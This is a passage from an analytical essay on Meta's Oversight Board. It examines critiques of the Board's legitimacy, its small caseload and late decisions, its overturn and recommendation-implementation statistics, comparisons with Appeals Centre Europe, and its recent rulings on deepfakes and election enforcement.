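Helfer and Land acknowledge that the comparison with tribunals also has a weakness. Many states stand behind a human rights treaty, but Meta alone created the Board, which makes the Board easier for Meta to ignore. Tribunals often expanded their own powers, and states mostly tolerated it. The Board has done some of this, for instance by giving much broader advice than Meta expected, but it needed Meta's agreement before it could review posts left up, order warning screens or pilot cases about accounts. Meta also cut the Board's funding in 2026.

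In *Meta's Oversight Board* (2022), which Douek cites, David Wong and Luciano Floridi count the Board's willingness to overrule Meta among its strengths, along with its ability to make moderation more transparent. Douek agrees about the transparency but is less impressed by the overruling, because Meta has often admitted its mistake before the Board rules.

### Experts nobody elected

Better reasoning wouldn't satisfy people who object that no electorate chose the members. Blayne Haggart and Clara Iglesias Keller wrote about democratic legitimacy in 2021, and Brenda Dvoskin has done so in several articles. One is subtitled *From Reason to Will*, which points to the difficulty. Experts can give good reasons for a rule without showing that the people living under it have agreed to it.

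Judges usually aren't elected either, but they apply laws that an elected legislature can rewrite, and users have no such hold over Meta's rules.

Board members have tried to involve the public by inviting comments on their cases. In the nudity cases of 2023, many comments came from trans and non-binary people, and the Board explained how their evidence had affected its thinking, which Douek found unusual. After the Trump case, the Board thanked people for their comments but gave no sign that the comments had changed anything. Most comments come from wealthier and English-speaking regions, and Dvoskin points out that many organisations lack the resources to answer every invitation. In a passage that Douek quotes, Dvoskin writes that "the view from nowhere" has so far prevailed at the Board, despite its interest in consulting people.

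Helfer and Land reply that users accept the Board's authority when they open an account, and that its reading of human rights law binds nobody else. This consent is weak, because people join Instagram to see their friends' pictures and can't reject the clauses they dislike. People without accounts haven't agreed to anything, though a post can harm them too. Helfer and Land concede that signing up doesn't settle the matter. They say the Board's standing with outsiders will depend on such things as fair procedures, wide consultation and persuasive reasons, the last of which is the subject of Douek's complaint.

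Klonick could accept much of the democratic objection, because she never expected the Board to be accountable to voters. She disagrees with the democratic critics about the value of taking part in a system you don't control. Abolishing the Board wouldn't satisfy those critics either, since its decisions would go back to Meta's unelected executives. Meta once let users vote on its rules, but "nobody voted", according to a headline in *The Verge*.

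## Caseload, speed and effect: what the record shows

By the end of June 2023, after almost three years, the Board had issued 45 decisions. The US Supreme Court wrote full opinions in 60 cases in its 2021 term alone, with nine justices to the Board's twenty or so members. Douek, who makes the comparison, doesn't think money is the problem. She cites Helfer and Land's finding that only one international human rights tribunal, the European Court of Human Rights, has a budget anywhere near the Board's. That court reviewed about 36,000 cases in 2021, while the Board decided 20. (The European Court rejects most applications without a full judgment, so the real gap is smaller, though still enormous.)

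Board members work part-time, which explains some of this. There are also fewer of them than the 40 Meta originally planned. In April 2023 the Board announced that the best number was 26, without explaining why, and by the time of its five-year report it had 21.

### How few appeals the Board hears

In 2022 users sent the Board an average of 3,537 appeals a day. The Board publicised this as one every 24 seconds and took it as a sign of strong demand. Douek compared the daily average with Meta's figures for the last quarter of that year, when each day Meta took action on about 35.6 million items and received 140,598 internal appeals. The Board therefore received about one appeal for every 40 made to Meta (2.5%) and about one for every 10,000 items Meta acted on (0.01%). (Douek's article prints the second figure as 0.0001%, mistakenly adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.0001.) The true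 share of decisions appealed to the Board is even lower, because Meta's total leaves out reported posts that it decided to keep up, which users can also appeal.

Appeals have since fallen. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, published in August 2025, gives 558,235 appeals for the year. That is a third more than in 2023 but less than half the 2022 total of about 1.3 million. The Board issued 65 decisions in 2024, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Only 32 of them were standard decisions, while 31 were summary decisions, a form the Board introduced in 2023, and two were expedited.

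The Board doesn't claim that it can hear everyone. In its five-year report, it replies that each ruling defends "not just one post but a principle", and that its recommendations change rules and systems for billions of people. A case from Colombia shows how that can work. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images, and its software removes every new copy of anything in them. A reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence, so the software deleted it whoever posted it. The Board told Meta to recheck any banked image that users kept appealing successfully, and Meta built a system to detect such cases, which protects far more people than restoring one cartoon would.

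This answers the complaint about numbers well, but it makes the Board's value depend mostly on recommendations, which Meta may refuse, and much less on the rulings Meta has promised to obey.

### The European alternative

The outside bodies certified under the Digital Services Act have to deal with any eligible complaint, whereas the Board picks a few important ones. Chu, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, argues that these bodies are more effective and more legitimate than the Board, partly because of the Board's ties to Meta, its narrow jurisdiction and its inability to give most users a remedy. She also thinks the European bodies should copy some of the Board's practices, such as consulting civil society and recommending changes to policy.

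Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that handles disputes about six platforms, decides far more cases than the Oversight Board. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received and over 10,200 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. Most of the eligible disputes were about Facebook and Instagram.

But 72% of those were default decisions, in which the Centre ruled for the user without seeing the disputed content because the platform hadn't sent it. Its staff actually reviewed 2,907 cases, still about 45 times the Board's output for 2024, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. People who had lost their accounts fared worst. More than 5,000 sent eligible disputes, but the Centre could review fewer than 150.

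The Centre's decisions don't bind the platforms either, and it gets no consistent information about whether they comply, though they sometimes do. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred as the rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March. Chu is right that European users can get a hearing much more easily than the Board's applicants can. But they still need the platform's cooperation to get a remedy, whereas Meta has carried out the Board's rulings on individual posts.

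### Late, and later than it looks

Douek and Tia Sewell wrote for Lawfare in July 2022 about how often the Board missed its ninety-day deadline, and by 2024 Douek wrote that "essentially every decision" came out late. The Board explained the delays in footnotes to its transparency reports, citing reasons such as members' leave and scheduling problems. Douek writes that the delays seemed to trouble nobody involved.

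The Board still missed its time limit in at least one prominent case in 2026. On 21 May it selected a case about a faked video of a UK politician, and it published its decision 119 days later, on 17 September (Oversight Board, *Portal de comentários públicos*, 2026). The user had posted the video the previous November.

Meeting the deadline wouldn't have helped the politician much, because posts get most of their attention in their first days. The Board made this point when it criticised Meta for leaving prominent users' harmful posts up during extra reviews. A ruling after ninety days can set a rule for later videos, but by then almost everyone who would see this one has seen it.

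The thirty-day expedited decisions come closer to being useful in a crisis. In 2023, the Board used one to restore, with a warning screen, a video of Hamas taking hostages. It issued two in 2024, which it called the biggest election year in modern history, and both were about the violence after Venezuela's election.

Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, but that average understates how long it takes to review a post. It includes default decisions, which the Centre can issue without reviewing the post if a platform has not sent the content within thirty days.

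### What "overturned" means

The Board reported that it had overturned Meta in 70% of its first year's decisions, but Meta and the Board often agreed that the original decision was wrong. When the Board shortlists a case, Meta reviews the post again, and in 2022 it decided that it had been wrong in 32 of 50 shortlisted cases. Meta then corrected those mistakes, but if the Board went on to decide one of the cases, it still recorded that it had "overturned" Meta's original decision.

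Douek compares this to auditing. Audits are useful, and Meta's own appeals process had missed these mistakes. But finding them is easier than making Meta accept a judgement it disputes, and the overturn rate counts both. Summary decisions at least identify the cases where Meta has already conceded. They made up nearly half of the Board's decisions in 2024.

The rate also doesn't measure how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board looks for unusual cases. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced "hundreds of billions" of items, so that could still mean more than a hundred million mistakes. The estimate is also a share of all content, while a user whose post was removed would rather know what share of *removals* were wrong.

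### How many recommendations Meta has followed

By the end of 2023, Meta had declined 50 of the Board's 251 recommendations. More recent totals depend heavily on what counts as following a recommendation.

In its five-year report, the Oversight Board says Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Its annual report for 2024 has almost the same figure, 74% of 317, but defines it much more loosely. There it includes recommendations that Meta is still working on and those that Meta says it was already following. The annual report also has a detailed breakdown, with the position in August 2025:

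| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

(The rows add up to 315, two short of the Board's total.) On this evidence, Meta has demonstrably carried out about a fifth of the recommendations in full and a third at least in part, which is far below 75%. That is still a respectable record for advice that Meta is free to ignore, and it had improved by 32 recommendations since the previous annual report.

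Meta's own count is even more favorable. The company says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility can end in refusal. In the Board's breakdown, Meta declined 46 recommendations, 12 of them after exploring feasibility.

Meta and the Board can also differ on what counts as completing a recommendation. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow posts, the Board asked it to admit former users to the new tool within three weeks of their applying. As proof, the Board wanted a list of those users with their waiting times. In its progress report for late 2025, Meta refused to share a list, citing privacy, and pointed to its new application portal. It then marked the recommendation as partly implemented and "complete". The Board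 had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the replacement. Meta closed that recommendation too, citing user feedback and a public log of updates.

This is a good reason for the Board to keep its own tally and demand proof, but the reason would be stronger if the Board quoted the strict figure in its publicity.

### Whether users are better off

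Douek objected to the Board's early statistics because a recommendation can change Meta without doing much for anyone else. The Board has since published more about what happens to users, and some of its evidence is better than what she had.

The most convincing example is a change to penalties. At the Board's suggestion, Meta began letting people who break a less serious rule for the first time take a short lesson instead of receiving a strike on their account. Over three months in early 2025, nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it. Everyone who finished avoided a penalty, which is a benefit regardless of one's theory about procedure. The figures don't measure whether they broke fewer rules afterwards.

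Data on what people post come much closer to showing the Board's effect on speech than changes to Meta's rules do. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, the Board's data team found that the number of daily posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5%. The team compared the months before and after the change without a comparison group, so events in the Middle East may account for some of the rise. It also counted only posts that Meta had left up, and the count can't show whether the additional posts were harmless.

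The figures for AI labels are larger but less informative. Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw 360 million labelled items on Facebook and clicked for more information on 6 million. On Instagram, they saw 330 million and clicked on 13 million. People evidently saw the labels, but the Board has no figures on whether the labels stopped anyone from being fooled.

### Faked videos, a recent test

The Board recommended those labels in 2024 as an alternative to removing AI-generated media, in a case about an altered video of President Biden. Meta began applying them that May.

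By March 2026 the Board was asking Meta for much more. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) called for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content, stronger detection tools, better labelling, and a way for users to see where a picture or video had come from. The Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, about a sexualised video impersonating a woman on Instagram, asked for stronger protection for people outside public life.

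A later case concerned a deepfake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another user reported it, but Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). The video and its album drew more than 5,000 views. Meta argued that its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" didn't automatically cover the councillor because she was an adult public figure, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reported when the Board took the case.

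On 17 September the Board ordered Meta to remove it, along with a second AI-generated video that mocked a young Muslim campaigner. Bell (2026) quoted the Board's description of Meta's rules in her headline, *Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. The Board also asked Meta to give priority to AI content that people report. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations. Meta welcomed the ruling on the campaigner's video and said it would comply.

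The councillor won because the fake contained hate speech against refugees, which Meta's rules already banned. If the forger had given her a more ordinary opinion that she didn't hold, that ban wouldn't have applied. The Board has been asking Meta to close this gap.

The episode also shows that a count of completed recommendations can record a success and miss the problems that remain. Meta introduced the labels the Board asked for in 2024, and the Board still lists them among its achievements. Two years later, the Board found Meta's protection against deepfakes fundamentally inadequate. Better fakes are part of the reason, but labels could never have done much for someone whose face a stranger had used.

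### Elections

In 2023, after a case about a Brazilian general's speech, the Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring how well it protects elections and to publish the results. Meta reported in June 2025 that it had done so, with a framework of eight "pillars". In its five-year report, the Board called this a positive step but admitted that it hadn't yet seen the framework in use.

On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs issued their statement on Meta's election errors. Besides removing the "No Kings" account, Meta had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, while he was standing for election. The co-chairs said that expert reviewers should have seen that case. They also complained that Meta publishes totals, such as how many accounts it has removed, but "has yet to establish public metrics" that show how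 well its enforcement works. The Board had asked for such metrics in 2023, and Meta had reported that the work was complete.

### What ordinary users think

Lawyers and journalists have largely accepted the Board, but they are a small part of its public. The number of appeals is a poor measure of everyone else's opinion, because people who don't appeal may distrust the Board, may never have heard of it or may have decided the post wasn't worth the trouble.

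*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) offers more direct evidence. In this experiment, American Facebook users saw moderation decisions with varying descriptions of who had made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier research had suggested that juries would do best. The result supports Meta's original choice of experts, but people may feel differently about a panel once they learn that the company pays for it.

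People cared more about whether they agreed with a decision than about who had made it. A panel that takes on the most divisive cases will therefore always struggle to win over the losing side, however good its procedure.
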